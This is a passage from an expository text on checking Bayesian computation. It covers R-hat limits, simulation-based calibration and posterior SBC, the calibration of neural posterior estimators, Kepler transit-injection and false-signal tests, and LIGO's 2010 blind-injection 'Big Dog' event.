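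R-hat failed here because it compares the chains only with one another. If two of the four chains had started at −10, R-hat would have been 11.6. Gu, Lakatos and Hamis (2026), in *The MCMC convergence graph*, started eight chains at random places on a target with two equal peaks and got an R-hat of 5.7. But random starts can still all lead to the same peak. If each start is equally likely to lead to either peak, this will happen with four chains in an eighth of runs. If only 5% of starts lead to the second peak, four chains will all miss it 81% of the time, and eight chains 66% of the time.

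Finding both peaks does not show how much probability each holds. In the test by Gu and colleagues, five chains settled on one peak and three on the other, although the peaks had equal weight.

A high R-hat can also come from the model rather than the sampler. Gu and colleagues fitted a model of how a drug moves between the blood and two other compartments of the body, using data from 65 people. Swapping the two compartments leaves the predicted concentrations unchanged. Three of the eight chains sampled one labelling and five sampled the other. R-hat was between 8 and 18 for the four exchange rates, but 1.002 for the rate at which the body eliminates the drug. Their method makes this pattern easy to see by calculating R-hat for each pair of chains and grouping the chains that agree. The method can only reveal posterior peaks that at least one chain has visited.

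More checks cannot remove the problem entirely. Matsui Smola proved that no finite list of checks can certify convergence, even if the analyst could compare each monitored average with its exact posterior value. Suppose the list contains ten averages, and we divide the parameter space into twelve regions and move a little probability between them. Keeping the ten averages and the total probability unchanged imposes eleven conditions on twelve amounts, so there is always some way to move the probability that satisfies them all. The proof then constructs a sampler whose error shrinks but still has this form after any finite number of steps.

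That worst case does not show that such errors are common. But *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that inaccurate chains pass the R-hat check with high probability for a class of samplers that have many parameters and draw every proposal from one fixed distribution.

Passing these checks is necessary for ordinary long chains, because chains that had all explored the posterior thoroughly would agree. Passing is never sufficient, because even perfect draws come from the posterior of whatever model the analyst wrote, and the checks cannot show whether that model is right. The straight-line regression that estimated a ten-point teaching effect as 7.3 points has a posterior that is easy to sample, so any number of chains would have agreed on the wrong answer.

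### Many short chains

Graphics processors can run hundreds of chains almost as fast as one, so an analyst can replace four long chains with hundreds of short ones. Ordinary R-hat works badly in this setting. Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *Nested R̂*, proved that, even after perfect warm-up, it typically settles no lower than

√(1 + 1/ESS per chain).

With ten effective draws per chain, R-hat is 1.05, and adding more chains does not lower it. In one test, 512 chains reached the target accuracy with a single draw each after warm-up, but R-hat could remain above 1.01 after 1,000 draws per chain.

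Their solution is to start the chains in groups. Chains in a group share a starting point but then move independently, and the analyst compares the group means. Random noise in a group's mean shrinks as the group gets larger, but any lasting influence of the starting point does not. *GPU-accelerated Bayesian inference for block-cave geometry recovery via muon tomography* (2026) used this design, with 256 chains in all, to infer the shape of an underground mine cavity from cosmic-ray particles. Some random noise always remains in the group means. If each group has eight chains and the analyst keeps one draw from each, fully converged chains still give about √(1 + 1/8), or 1.06, so the analyst has to allow for this excess before applying a strict limit.

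The number of starting points still matters. If 512 chains form four groups, they have only four starting points and can all miss one of two peaks as easily as four ordinary chains can. Starting points must also be far enough apart, because chains that start close together can agree while they are all still far from the peak. Margossian and colleagues showed for a single normal peak that the required spread grows with the average distance from the peak.

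### Many parameters and neural networks

Checking parameters one at a time can miss errors in how they vary together. If two parameters have a correlation of +0.9 in one chain and −0.9 in another, each parameter can have the same distribution in both chains, and both R-hat values will be 1. *NFDiag* (Nazli and Sellentin, 2026) trains a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns a whole probability distribution, on one chain or part of a chain, then checks whether the flow assigns similar probabilities to draws from another. In tests with up to 250 parameters, it found problems that R-hat and a multi-parameter version of ESS had missed. But it too compares draws only with other draws, so chains that had all missed the same peak would pass.

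Bayesian neural networks, which have a posterior distribution over their weights instead of a single trained value for each, combine several of these difficulties. Because the order of the hidden units is arbitrary, the posterior has an enormous number of equivalent peaks. Chains at different peaks have different values for individual weights even when they make the same predictions. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports this pattern, with reasonably good diagnostics for the networks' outputs and generally weaker ones for their weights. Its changes to the sampling usually improved the diagnostics for the weights but did not appreciably change the predictions. If the analyst wants to measure the predictions, R-hat for the predictions is the more relevant check.

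*Active and transfer learning with partially Bayesian neural networks* (2025) reports that, across all the weights that had a posterior distribution, 95–99% of R-hat values were between 1.0 and 1.1. This is weak evidence of convergence, because 1.1 is the older, looser limit and a few badly sampled weights could still affect the output.

*Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) handles the posterior's many peaks by training several networks separately and starting a short chain from each. The method was up to ten times faster than one based on a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and its predictions were as good or better. To save time, it omits the step that accepts or rejects each proposal, and it uses the step size to control the resulting error. Good predictions make the method useful, but they are limited evidence that the draws follow the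 posterior. The share of chains near each peak depends on where training ended and may not match the peak's posterior probability.

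## Recovery of parameters from fully simulated data

Simulated data can expose a sampler that passes R-hat and every other check on its own output but draws from the wrong distribution. But comparing the draws with a single true value shows little. Suppose a parameter θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the data are one reading y, equal to θ plus normal noise of variance 1. If the true θ is 0 and noise makes the reading 2.1, the correct posterior has a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the true value is about 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. A faulty program that set both variances to 10 would return the same mean with a standard deviation of 2.2. The true value would then be within half a standard deviation of the mean, and the faulty program would look better than the correct one.

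Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, used this example to argue that a test needs many simulations with many different true values. In simulation-based calibration (SBC), the tester draws a true value from the prior, simulates a data set from it, runs the sampler on the data, and counts how many of the sampler's draws fall below the true value. This count is called the true value's rank, and with 99 draws it can be anything from 0 to 99. The tester repeats this hundreds or thousands of times and plots a histogram of the ranks. If the model code and the sampler are both correct, the histogram is flat apart from random variation.

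### Why the ranks must be uniform

The probability of any pair of parameter and data can be written in two ways:

p(θ) p(y | θ) = p(y) p(θ | y).

The left side describes the tester drawing a parameter from the prior and then simulating data from that parameter. The right side describes drawing the data first and then a parameter from the posterior for those data. Both procedures produce the same pairs with the same probabilities, so for any given data set, the true value is distributed exactly like a draw from the posterior.

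A correct sampler's 99 draws come from the same posterior as the true value. Together with the true value, they make 100 independent draws, so the true value has a 1% probability of taking each rank from 0 (the smallest) to 99 (the largest).

Uniform ranks also imply correct coverage. The range from the 5th to the 95th of the 99 sorted draws contains the true value whenever that value's rank is between 5 and 94, which is 90 of the 100 possible ranks. But this coverage is an average over true values drawn from the prior. In the one-reading example, a correct 90% interval contains a true value of 0 in 98% of repetitions but a true value of 2 in only 63%, because the prior pulls the estimate towards 0. The average can therefore mislead someone who mainly wants to measure unusual values.

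### How the test developed

John Geweke proposed an earlier test in 2004. It alternates between simulating data from the current parameters and using the sampler to draw new parameters given those data. If the sampler is correct, the parameters drawn over a long run follow the prior, so Geweke compared their averages with the prior's. Talts and colleagues explain that the parameters change slowly from step to step because they and the data depend strongly on each other. If the example had 100 readings instead of one, successive parameter values would have a correlation of 0.99, and about 200 steps would give as much information as one independent draw.

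In 2006, Samantha Cook, Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin avoided the slow chain by drawing new parameters from the prior for each data set. They calculated the share of draws below each true value, converted these shares to a normal scale, and tested whether the results looked normal. But if a true value is below all the draws, its share is 0, which becomes minus infinity on the normal scale. Successive draws from a Markov chain also resemble each other, so they cluster, and the true value falls outside the cluster too often. When Talts and colleagues applied the 2006 test to a simple linear regression, which Stan fits very accurately, it wrongly indicated serious problems.

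They fixed this by using whole-number ranks, which are exactly uniform for any number of independent draws, and by thinning each chain, for example by keeping every tenth draw if the effective sample size is a tenth of the number of draws. With both changes, the regression passed.

Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, showed that Geweke's condition and the rank test are not equivalent, though the literature often treats them as if they were. They constructed wrong posteriors that meet Geweke's condition but fail the rank test, and others that do the reverse. They suspect that the difference rarely matters in practice.

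### Reading the histogram

A U-shaped histogram means that the sampler's posteriors are too narrow on average, so the true value lands among the lowest or highest ranks too often. A hump means that the posteriors are too wide, so the true value lands near the middle too often. A slope indicates bias. The histogram rises to the right when the draws are too low, because the true value then ranks high, and it falls when the draws are too high.

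Talts and colleagues found that, in the original form of the eight-schools model, the sampler's draws for the spread between schools were too large, so the true values ranked too low. The slope of the rank histogram showed the direction of the error, which divergences do not. The histogram for the rewritten model was flat.

The shape does not identify the cause, though. Talts and colleagues also got a U-shaped histogram when they drew true values from a prior with a standard deviation of 10 and fitted a model whose prior had a standard deviation of 1, even though the sampler worked correctly. Unthinned chains can produce spikes at both ends too. Modrák and colleagues point out that a failure shows only that the simulator, the model code and the sampler are not all consistent with each other.

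Random variation can also mask small errors. Talts and colleagues tested INLA, a fast approximate method, on a model of HIV prevalence across Kenya. With 1,000 simulations, every bar of the rank histogram was within the expected range. A more sensitive plot, of the cumulative share of ranks, showed slightly too many low ranks. They still considered the approximation good for Kenya, where prevalence was about 5.4%.

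### A variance mistaken for a standard deviation

For the single reading, the correct posterior has a mean of y/2 and a variance of 1/2. If the programmer calculates the variance correctly but passes it to a function that expects a standard deviation, the draws have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.71.

The estimate is still y/2, so a plot of estimates against true values would look the same as for correct code. R-hat would be close to 1, because every chain would sample the same wrong distribution. But the 90% interval is now y/2 ± 0.82 instead of y/2 ± 1.16. The difference between the true value and y/2 still has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the interval contains the true value only about 75% of the time.

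The histogram is U-shaped. The lowest and highest tenths of the ranks each hold 18% of the true values, while the two middle tenths each hold 7%. In 200 simulations, about 36 true values would fall in the lowest tenth, nearly four standard errors more than the 20 expected if the ranks were uniform.

This mistake is easy to make, and Talts and colleagues made it in their paper. They give the posterior for the reading of 2.1 a standard deviation of 0.5, which makes the truth seem more than two standard deviations away. Their argument for running many simulations doesn't depend on this error.

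### A sampler that ignores the data

Bürkner and colleagues explain that a sampler passes the basic test even if it doesn't use the data and returns draws from the prior. In the one-reading example, its 90% interval is always −1.64 to 1.64, and it contains the true value 90% of the time.

The wrong posterior passes the rank test because its errors for different data sets cancel. Three quarters of the true values fall in the upper half of the ranks when y is positive, and in the lower half when y is negative. Modrák and colleagues proved that errors cancel in this way whenever a wrong posterior for some quantity passes the test.

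Their solution is to rank a quantity that depends on both the parameter and the data, and the likelihood is a good default. For each simulated data set, the tester calculates the likelihood at the true value and at each posterior draw, then ranks the true value's likelihood among the others. The ranks should again be uniform, because the true value is still just another posterior draw.

In the one-reading example, ranking by likelihood means ranking by closeness to the reading, y. Because y came from the true value, the true value tends to be closer to y than a draw from the prior. The true value has the higher likelihood about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a correct sampler. About 24% of the true values fall in the top tenth of the likelihood ranks and fewer than 1% in the bottom tenth, so the histogram slopes steeply upwards.

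Modrák and colleagues tested this on a model with two parameters and three data points. When the sampler returned the prior, the parameter ranks looked fine, but the likelihood ranks showed large discrepancies after a handful of simulations. When the sampler ignored one of the three data points, it took about 20 simulations to detect the problem. When it ignored one of 20 data points, the likelihood of the whole data set showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations, but the problem showed up fairly quickly in the likelihood of the ignored point. A bug that skips one point in a large data set may therefore go unnoticed unless the tester happens to check that point's likelihood.

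They also proved that for any wrong posterior, some data-dependent quantity will fail the test. Their proof uses the ratio of the correct posterior to the sampler's, which nobody can calculate without the correct posterior. The likelihood is a practical substitute. It can miss errors, although they had trouble finding plausible ones that it would miss.

### Posterior contraction

Calibration does not show how much the data have narrowed the posterior. Posterior contraction measures this:

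contraction = 1 − (posterior variance / prior variance).

A value of 0 means that the data provided no information about the parameter, and a value near 1 means that they determined it almost completely. Correct code gives 0.5 for one reading and 0.75 for three, while the sampler that ignores the data gives 0.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) fits a model of choice under uncertainty to the decisions of language models and shows why both measures are necessary. In 999 simulations, the ranks of each parameter were uniform, but the data only weakly identified two of the parameters jointly.

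Contraction means little unless the posterior is calibrated. The code with the variance bug gives a contraction of 0.75 after one reading, which correct code reaches only after three. The prior can also inflate contraction. In the product model, the contraction for the source's strength was 0.5 on the log scale only because of the prior on the detector's sensitivity.

### Testing near the observed data

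Analysts often choose broad priors, and most true values drawn from them produce data quite unlike the real data. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) can then miss a fault that affects only parameter values consistent with the real data, or report one that affects only implausible data sets. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior SBC*, instead draw each true value from the posterior for the real data. They simulate a new data set from that value, fit the model to the real and new data together, and rank the true value among the resulting draws.

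Suppose the real reading is 1, so the posterior has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. The tester draws θ from this posterior and simulates a second reading y′. The correct posterior given both readings has mean (1 + y′)/3 and variance 1/3. The ranks are uniform because the first posterior serves as the prior for the second reading, so the original argument applies.

The second fit has to include the real data. Andrew Gelman, in a blog post on the difficulties of SBC, suggested fitting the new data alone, but noted that this would not give the usual coverage. In *Approximate posterior recalibration*, Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) calculated that in the one-reading model, when the real reading is 1, the true value is on average 0.35 posterior standard deviations above the new posterior mean. This happens even if the computation is exact, because a fit without the real reading pulls the estimate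 back towards 0.

Säilynoja and colleagues tested a hierarchical model with 50 groups of five observations, in its original form and in a rewritten form that avoids the funnel when each group has little data. Both forms passed ordinary SBC with 500 simulations. The researchers then ran posterior SBC on two particular data sets. Where the groups differed greatly and the noise was small, the original form was well calibrated, but the rewritten form had errors in the overall mean and the spread between groups. Where the groups were similar and the noise was large, the original form overestimated the spread, and the rewritten form was much better. Ordinary SBC had averaged over both situations and many easier ones.

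The opposite happened in a model of hare and lynx populations fitted to the numbers of pelts a fur company collected between 1900 and 1920. Ordinary SBC indicated a possible calibration problem in the likelihood ranks, but posterior SBC found none near the historical data. The broad prior had generated many unrealistic population histories that were hard to fit. Posterior SBC was also faster, taking 2.5 hours for 500 simulations, while ordinary SBC took 6.5 hours for 250.

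Posterior SBC can still miss faults because errors can also cancel within the posterior, though this is less likely in a smaller region. A sampler that has missed a distant peak is also unlikely to draw true values from that peak. *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (Picchini, 2026) generalises the method by drawing true values from a widened version of the posterior. That seems wise when the analyst suspects that the original is too narrow.

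### Testing many parameters at once

Like R-hat, the ranks of individual parameters can miss wrong correlations. Modrák and colleagues simulated a case in which two parameters had a posterior correlation of 0.8, but the sampler drew them independently. Each parameter on its own had the right distribution, so its ranks were uniform. But the sampler's draws of the difference between the two parameters were 2.2 times as spread out as they should have been, and those of their sum were about 25% too narrow. The ranks of the sum, the difference and the likelihood all revealed the error, and those of the likelihood showed serious problems soonest.

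*Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (2023) introduced a more general test, Tests of Accuracy with Random Points (TARP). The tester picks a random reference point in the full parameter space, measures its distance to the true values, and calculates the share of posterior draws that are closer to the reference point than the true values are. This is a rank test on distances, so the shares should be uniformly distributed. The test needs only draws from the posterior, which makes it practical with many parameters.

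Papers usually show the results as a curve of actual coverage against stated coverage. *A Simulation Based Inference Approach to Modelling of Type Ia Supernova Populations* (2026) takes a curve below the diagonal to mean that the posteriors are too narrow, and one above it to mean that they are too wide.

A sampler that returns the prior will pass TARP, just as it passes ordinary SBC, if the reference points do not depend on the data. In the one-reading model, it fails if the tester uses y itself as the reference point, because distance from y gives the same ordering as the likelihood. In theory, a posterior that has correct coverage for every way of choosing the points must be exact. But *Coverage is not enough* (2026), a cosmology study, cautions that nobody can test every choice, and that a real test also uses a limited number of simulations and draws.

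### Neural networks that estimate posteriors

A neural posterior estimator is a neural network that replaces the sampler. The analyst simulates many pairs of parameters and data, then trains the network on them to turn a data set into a posterior distribution. The trained network usually needs less than a second for a new data set, so SBC can take only seconds. Because the network produces no Markov chains, R-hat and divergences don't apply.

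These estimators can be badly overconfident. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, tested several neural methods and older simulation-based ones, and found that all of them could return overly narrow posteriors. Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, argues that this is worse than returning overly wide ones, because a posterior that is too narrow can rule out the right value, not just fail to rule out a wrong one.

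Neural networks that estimate posteriors can become overconfident partly because of how they are trained. Regier (2026) explains in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* that the usual training objective rewards a network for putting as much probability as possible on the true parameters of its training examples. A flexible network can do this by making its posteriors extremely narrow around those values. Stopping the training early limits the problem, but by then the network may have overfitted the posterior variance while still underfitting the mean.

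Regier's remedy is to estimate the mean and the spread separately. The method divides the simulations into several parts and predicts the parameters for each part with a network trained on the others. A second network then learns the shape of the posterior from the errors of these predictions, which show how far off the first network is on examples it has not seen. In Regier's experiments, this method predicted unseen parameters better than standard training and usually improved calibration. It helped most when there were many parameters and few simulations.

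Hermans and colleagues also found that combining several networks made the posteriors more reliable. Delaunoy developed balancing, a training constraint that favours posteriors that are calibrated or slightly too wide, and used Bayesian neural networks when simulations were scarce. In *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026) trained the network for the worst case among distributions close to the simulated one, which consistently improved coverage on their benchmarks.

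Good average calibration may not hold for the real data. Säilynoja and colleagues trained networks to fit two models of human decisions that combine behaviour with brain recordings. Both networks passed ordinary SBC. Posterior SBC on two real data sets showed at most minor problems with the first network. The second network was severely miscalibrated on both data sets for one parameter, the average time the brain takes to encode what a person sees.

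### Correcting the intervals

Rank tests check whether a posterior is exactly right, but the analyst already knows that the posterior from an approximate method isn't. Gelman argued in a blog post for measuring the size of the miscalibration instead. Cai and colleagues also use that measurement to correct the intervals.

For each simulated data set, a score is calculated by dividing the difference between the true value and the posterior mean by the posterior standard deviation. Over many simulations, these scores should have a standard deviation of 1. If it is larger, the posterior for the real data is widened by that factor. For the variance bug, the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, and widening the posterior by this factor restores the correct posterior exactly.

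Cai and colleagues tested the method on the one-parameter normal model after deliberately making its posterior three times too narrow. The method estimated a correction factor of 3.08, and the corrected 90% intervals contained the true value 90.9% of the time. They then applied it to a fast approximation of the eight-schools model. The correct posteriors for the average effect were about twice as wide as the approximate ones, but the method estimated a factor of about 2.5. The extra width was needed because the approximate posteriors were also off-centre, by amounts that varied between data sets. The corrected intervals therefore had the right coverage but were wider than those of an accurate sampler.

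*Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation* (2026) uses a similar idea for a neural estimator, choosing the correction that makes the rank histograms as flat as possible. It applies the same correction across the whole parameter space, because a varying one would have required many more simulations.

Widening intervals is reasonable when a better sampler would need too much computation. It should not replace looking for the cause, since a bug that makes intervals too narrow may also cause errors that widening cannot fix. The method also makes no change to the intervals of a sampler that just returns the prior, because they already have the right coverage.

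### When the model is wrong

Because SBC simulates data from the fitted model, it cannot detect misspecification. Suppose the real noise in the one-reading example has a variance of 4, but the model assumes 1. The simulations also use 1, so the ranks are uniform and the 90% intervals cover 90% of the simulated true values. On data with the real noise, the intervals would cover only 70%. Posterior SBC has the same limitation even though it starts from real data, because it still simulates the new data from the fitted model.

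Analysts can do better by simulating data with a more detailed model than the one they fit. *The Three Hundred Project* (De Luca, Bourdin and colleagues, 2026) did this for a method of measuring the Hubble constant, the present expansion rate of the universe. The method compares two estimates of the temperature of hot gas in galaxy clusters. The first comes from the gas's X-ray spectrum, and the second from its X-ray brightness combined with its effect on background radiation at millimetre wavelengths. The second estimate depends on the cluster's assumed distance and shape, so the ratio of the two gives information about the distance, and hence about the Hubble constant.

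That ratio is the product C × B, where C depends on the expansion rate and B on how far the cluster departs from a smooth sphere. One cluster's ratio is not enough to determine C and B separately, just as the detector reading was not enough to determine the source's strength and the detector's sensitivity separately. The researchers therefore got information about B from detailed simulations of how gas and dark matter form clusters. They fitted the simplified spherical model to 324 simulated clusters, each viewed from three directions, and calculated B for all 972 views.

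The median of B was 0.99 for settled clusters, so the spherical model worked well for them, but it was 1.12 for disturbed clusters. Since C grows with the square root of the Hubble constant, someone who treated a typical disturbed cluster as a sphere would overestimate the constant by about 25%. SBC on the spherical model alone would not have revealed this bias.

De Luca and colleagues then used the distribution of B, given a cluster's shape or state, as a prior. To test the whole analysis, they drew values of B from the simulated clusters, chose a Hubble constant of 74 kilometres per second per megaparsec, and added measurement errors. Over 1,000 mock samples of 116 clusters each, the average bias was generally below 0.17%. The uncertainty σ for N clusters followed

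σ² = σ₀²/N + σₛ²,

with σ₀ about 27 and σₛ between 0.6 and 0.8, in the same units as the constant. This gives a precision of about 4% with 100 clusters and 1.5% with 1,000. Beyond roughly 1,200 to 1,900 clusters, depending on the version of the prior, σₛ dominates and adding more clusters helps little.

They also ran SBC with 200 simulated data sets, this time drawing B from the fitted prior. The 68% intervals for the Hubble constant contained the true value 69–70% of the time, and the 95% intervals 94–95% of the time. But the posteriors for the matter density and helium abundance were about as wide as their priors (contraction close to zero), so the method measures the Hubble constant but needs outside values for the other two quantities. Moving the centres of their priors by about 5% generally changed the estimated Hubble constant by less than 1%.

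The most important limitation is that the mock clusters and the prior for B came from the same set of simulations. If real clusters have a different distribution of B, the analysis could be biased and still pass these tests. De Luca and colleagues acknowledge that B may depend on the simulation. The same project has simulated these clusters with different gas physics, which produced hotter and thinner gas at their centres. Drawing the mock clusters from that version while keeping the existing prior would be a harder test and would show how much of the 0.17% figure depends on using the same simulations for both.

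## Signals added to real telescope and detector data

Adding an artificial signal to a real recording can avoid part of the problem that De Luca and colleagues faced, because only the signal is simulated.

Data from the Kepler space telescope contain false signals that a simulator might leave out. Kepler watched about 200,000 stars over four years and rolled every 90 days or so, which moved each star to a different detector chip. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues, 2017) explains that some chips had strong bands of electronic noise. A star that landed on one of these chips once a year could seem to dim at yearly intervals, and the search software often reported a planet with a period of about 372 days, the time Kepler took to circle the Sun. A true twin of the Earth would have almost the same period. Noise simulated as independent random errors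 would have produced none of these false planets.

### An artificial transit from pixels to catalogue

Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues (2020) describe the last and largest test of Kepler's software in *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV*. They added one artificial planet to each of 146,295 stars. For most stars, they drew the orbital period at random between 0.5 and 500 days, then chose the planet's radius so that the expected strength of the signal fell between 0 and 20. This strength is the combined significance of all the planet's transits, in units of the noise. The software reports a signal only if its strength is above 7.1, so the range included signals far too weak to report as well as ones that were easy to detect.

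The team dimmed the star's pixels at the right times and ran the software as usual. The software added up the pixels around the star to get a brightness for every half hour, corrected for the instrument's systematic errors, removed regular oscillations, and rescaled the noise to be equally strong at all frequencies. It then searched for repeating dips, counting a signal as a detection only if it had at least three transits. After each detection, it fitted the transits, cut those hours out of the record and searched again. A separate program, the Robovetter, then classified detections as planet candidates or rejected them.

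The search recovered 45,281 of the artificial planets, or 31%. That share means little by itself because the team deliberately made many signals too weak to find. The recovery rate at each signal strength is more useful. It rises from zero to a plateau, typically 90–95%, for strong signals. The plateau was 97% for stars with little slow variability and 90% for stars with a lot of it. The plateau also fell from about 95% at orbital periods below 300 days to between 87% and 91% at the longest periods, where the planets most like the Earth would be.

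The median recovered signal also had only 95% of its predicted strength. Part of the loss occurred because the software tries a finite grid of periods, start times and durations, so its best match is usually slightly off.

This test covered nearly the whole chain, but the team added the transits after the software had calibrated the raw pixels, so the test could not reveal a loss in that step. The artificial planets had circular orbits and crossed stars that had no spots. None of them orbited a pair of stars, so the recovery rates don't apply to planets that do. Those planets transit at irregular times, and the search is so poorly suited to them that all of Kepler's confirmed examples are missing from the final catalogue.

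The injection tests and the real search must also use the same rules. A bug in the real search let through 1,498 signals with three transits that the software should have rejected. Some of the injection tests ran without the bug, so Thompson and colleagues left these signals out of the catalogue, even though a few might be real planets with long periods.

### One signal per star, or thousands

Running the software from the pixels onwards takes a lot of computing, so each star got only one artificial planet. This gives a good average over many stars but reveals little about any single star. If the search recovers 90% of strong signals, every star might have a 90% recovery rate, or the search might always succeed on 90% of stars and always fail on the rest. With one injection per star, both cases give the same result.

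To find out how detection varies from star to star, the Kepler team also added transits to the finished brightness records and searched only near the injected periods. This took so much less computing that they could run about 600,000 injections on each of roughly 100 stars and about 2,000 on each of roughly 30,000 stars, or around 60 million injections in each set. The search did worse on stars whose noise stayed high when averaged over many hours. Christiansen and colleagues then used this property to explain most of the differences they had seen between stars of different temperature and brightness.

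But these flux-level tests add the signal after the software has turned pixels into a brightness record, so they can't show what is lost in that step. An analyst with the resources to run both pixel-level and flux-level tests should do so, as the Kepler team did. If there are only enough resources for one, I would choose the pixel-level test for measuring a population of planets and the flux-level test for studying a particular star.

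### Detections that must be false

The search produced 32,534 signals, most of them false. The Robovetter sorted them using fixed rules. For example, it checked the shape of the dips and whether alternate dips had different depths, which suggests a pair of stars. In earlier years, people had made these decisions by eye. Automation allowed the team to apply the same rules to tens of thousands of artificial signals. The Robovetter accepted 85.2% of the artificial planets that the search had found.

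This figure does not measure how many false signals the Robovetter also accepts. Recovery rates can be high even where false signals are common. Christiansen and colleagues were surprised to find that the search recovered artificial planets about as well on the chips with the worst electronic noise as on the others.

To measure false detections, Thompson and colleagues needed negative controls with realistic noise and no planets. They made one set by turning the brightness records upside down. This turns a transit into a brief brightening, which the search does not detect, while noise that goes up as often as down still produces false dips. They made the other set by reordering the years of data. A real planet's transits then no longer repeat at regular intervals, but noise lasting hours or days remains intact.

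Turning the data upside down doesn't reproduce the false signals that occur when a cosmic ray damages a pixel, because the sudden drop in brightness and the recovery look different when inverted. Reordering the years breaks up many of the false planets with 372-day periods, so that control contains too few of them. Together, the two sets resembled the real false signals reasonably well, although the shares of signals rejected differed by as much as 40% for some tests and periods. The team also removed stars with known eclipses or possible planets, because an upside-down transit is easy to reject and would have made the Robovetter look better than it was.

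That left 28,735 false signals, of which the Robovetter accepted 119. It therefore rejected 99.6%, but this does not make the catalogue 99.6% reliable. If E is the share of false signals that the Robovetter rejects, and it rejects F real detections and accepts P, then

reliability = 1 − (F/P) × (1 − E)/E.

The ratio of rejected to accepted detections, F/P, matters as much as E, the fraction of false signals rejected. For weak signals with periods of 200 to 500 days around stars broadly like the Sun, the Robovetter rejected 98.9% of the false signals. The published reliability of about 50% implies that it rejected roughly 45 detections for each one it accepted. For every 100 candidates, it would have rejected about 4,500 detections, and about 50 of the candidates would be false.

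Small errors in E therefore have large effects on the estimated reliability. For weak signals in the same range of periods around all types of star, the inverted data gave E = 98.5% and a reliability of 24%. The reordered data gave 99.1% and 51%, and the two datasets combined gave a reliability of 37%. Thompson and colleagues think the truth probably lies between the two separate estimates, so the reliability of this part of the catalogue is quite uncertain. They also used the same artificial planets and false signals to help choose the Robovetter's thresholds and to measure its performance, which may make the results slightly too favourable.

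### From candidates to planets

The final catalogue contains 4,034 planet candidates. For orbital periods under 100 days, the vetting completeness is above 85% and the reliability is above 98%. For weak signals with periods of 200 to 500 days around Sun-like stars, completeness is 76.7% and reliability is 50.5%.

Suppose an astronomer has 100 candidates of this last kind. Multiplying by the reliability gives about 50 real signals. The Robovetter accepts 76.7% of real signals, so dividing by 0.767 gives about 66 real signals that reached it. The astronomer must then allow for the signals that the search never found, and for the planets that never pass in front of their stars as seen from Kepler. A planet in the Earth's orbit around a star like the Sun has about a 1 in 215 chance of being aligned so that it does.

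Omitting reliability would double the estimate. An earlier analysis found that the estimated frequency of small planets in Earth-like orbits changed by a factor of about ten depending on whether a few candidates were real.

The Robovetter gives each detection a score, and Thompson and colleagues checked the correction by keeping only detections that scored above 0.6. This stricter threshold raised the reliability for weak, long-period signals around all stars from 37% to 85%, while the completeness stayed above 50%. The raw number of candidates fell sharply, but the corrected number changed by only about one standard error. This is encouraging, because a serious error in the correction for either completeness or reliability would probably have made the corrected number shift with the threshold.

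Known planets and known false signals provided another check. The Robovetter rejected 44 of 2,279 confirmed planets. One was Kepler-10b, a rocky planet with a period of 0.84 days. The software had distorted its transits while removing regular oscillations. The Robovetter also accepted 106 of 2,713 signals that astronomers had already shown to be false, many of them from pairs of stars that eclipse each other. The catalogue's reliability figures count only false signals from noise and from the variability of stars, so they do not cover those from eclipsing pairs.

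### The secret signal of September 2010

Gravitational waves are ripples in space that slightly stretch and squeeze distances as they pass. As of 2010, nobody had detected one directly. Teams were using the LIGO detectors, at Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana, and the Virgo detector in Italy to search for the waves that two black holes or neutron stars emit as they spiral together. They often tested the equipment by moving the detectors' mirrors as a passing wave would.

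Most people knew about these tests, but the analysts had also agreed that a few colleagues could add signals in secret. These colleagues could add one, several or none, and kept the details in a sealed envelope until the analysis was complete. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves* explains that the aim was to test the whole procedure, including human judgement, and find problems that other tests would miss. Weinstein (2017), in *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO*, describes the secrecy as a guard against confirmation bias. Because a promising signal could be real or injected, scientists hoping for a Nobel Prize had a reason to doubt it, and those who suspected an injection could not safely ignore it.

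On 16 September 2010, the detectors recorded a strong signal that rose in frequency, as the signal from a merger should. The scientists on duty noticed it within minutes. They knew it might be artificial but treated it as real, and they asked astronomers at several telescopes to look for light from the same event. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so people called it the Big Dog.

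The analysts then had to work out how often noise alone could produce such an event. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes how they shifted one detector's data in time relative to the other's. A real wave reaches both sites within about a hundredth of a second, so any match between records shifted by more than that must be accidental. These time shifts serve the same purpose as Kepler's inverted light curves.

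With 100 time shifts, the team could say only that noise would produce such a strong event less than once in 23 years. They then used every shift that was a multiple of five seconds over four months of data, which gave the equivalent of 200,000 years of observing. Five accidental matches were at least as strong as the candidate, or one per 40,000 years. Because the team had searched six categories of event, they reported a rate of one in 7,000 years.

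All five matches paired the candidate's own signal at Hanford with noise at Livingston. When the team left out eight seconds around the candidate, no match was as strong. Weinstein calls these matches "little dogs" and thinks there is no right answer about whether to remove them. Removing them assumes that the candidate is real, which is what the team was testing, but if it is real, keeping them makes the noise look worse than it is. The team included them in the reported rate, which was the more cautious choice.

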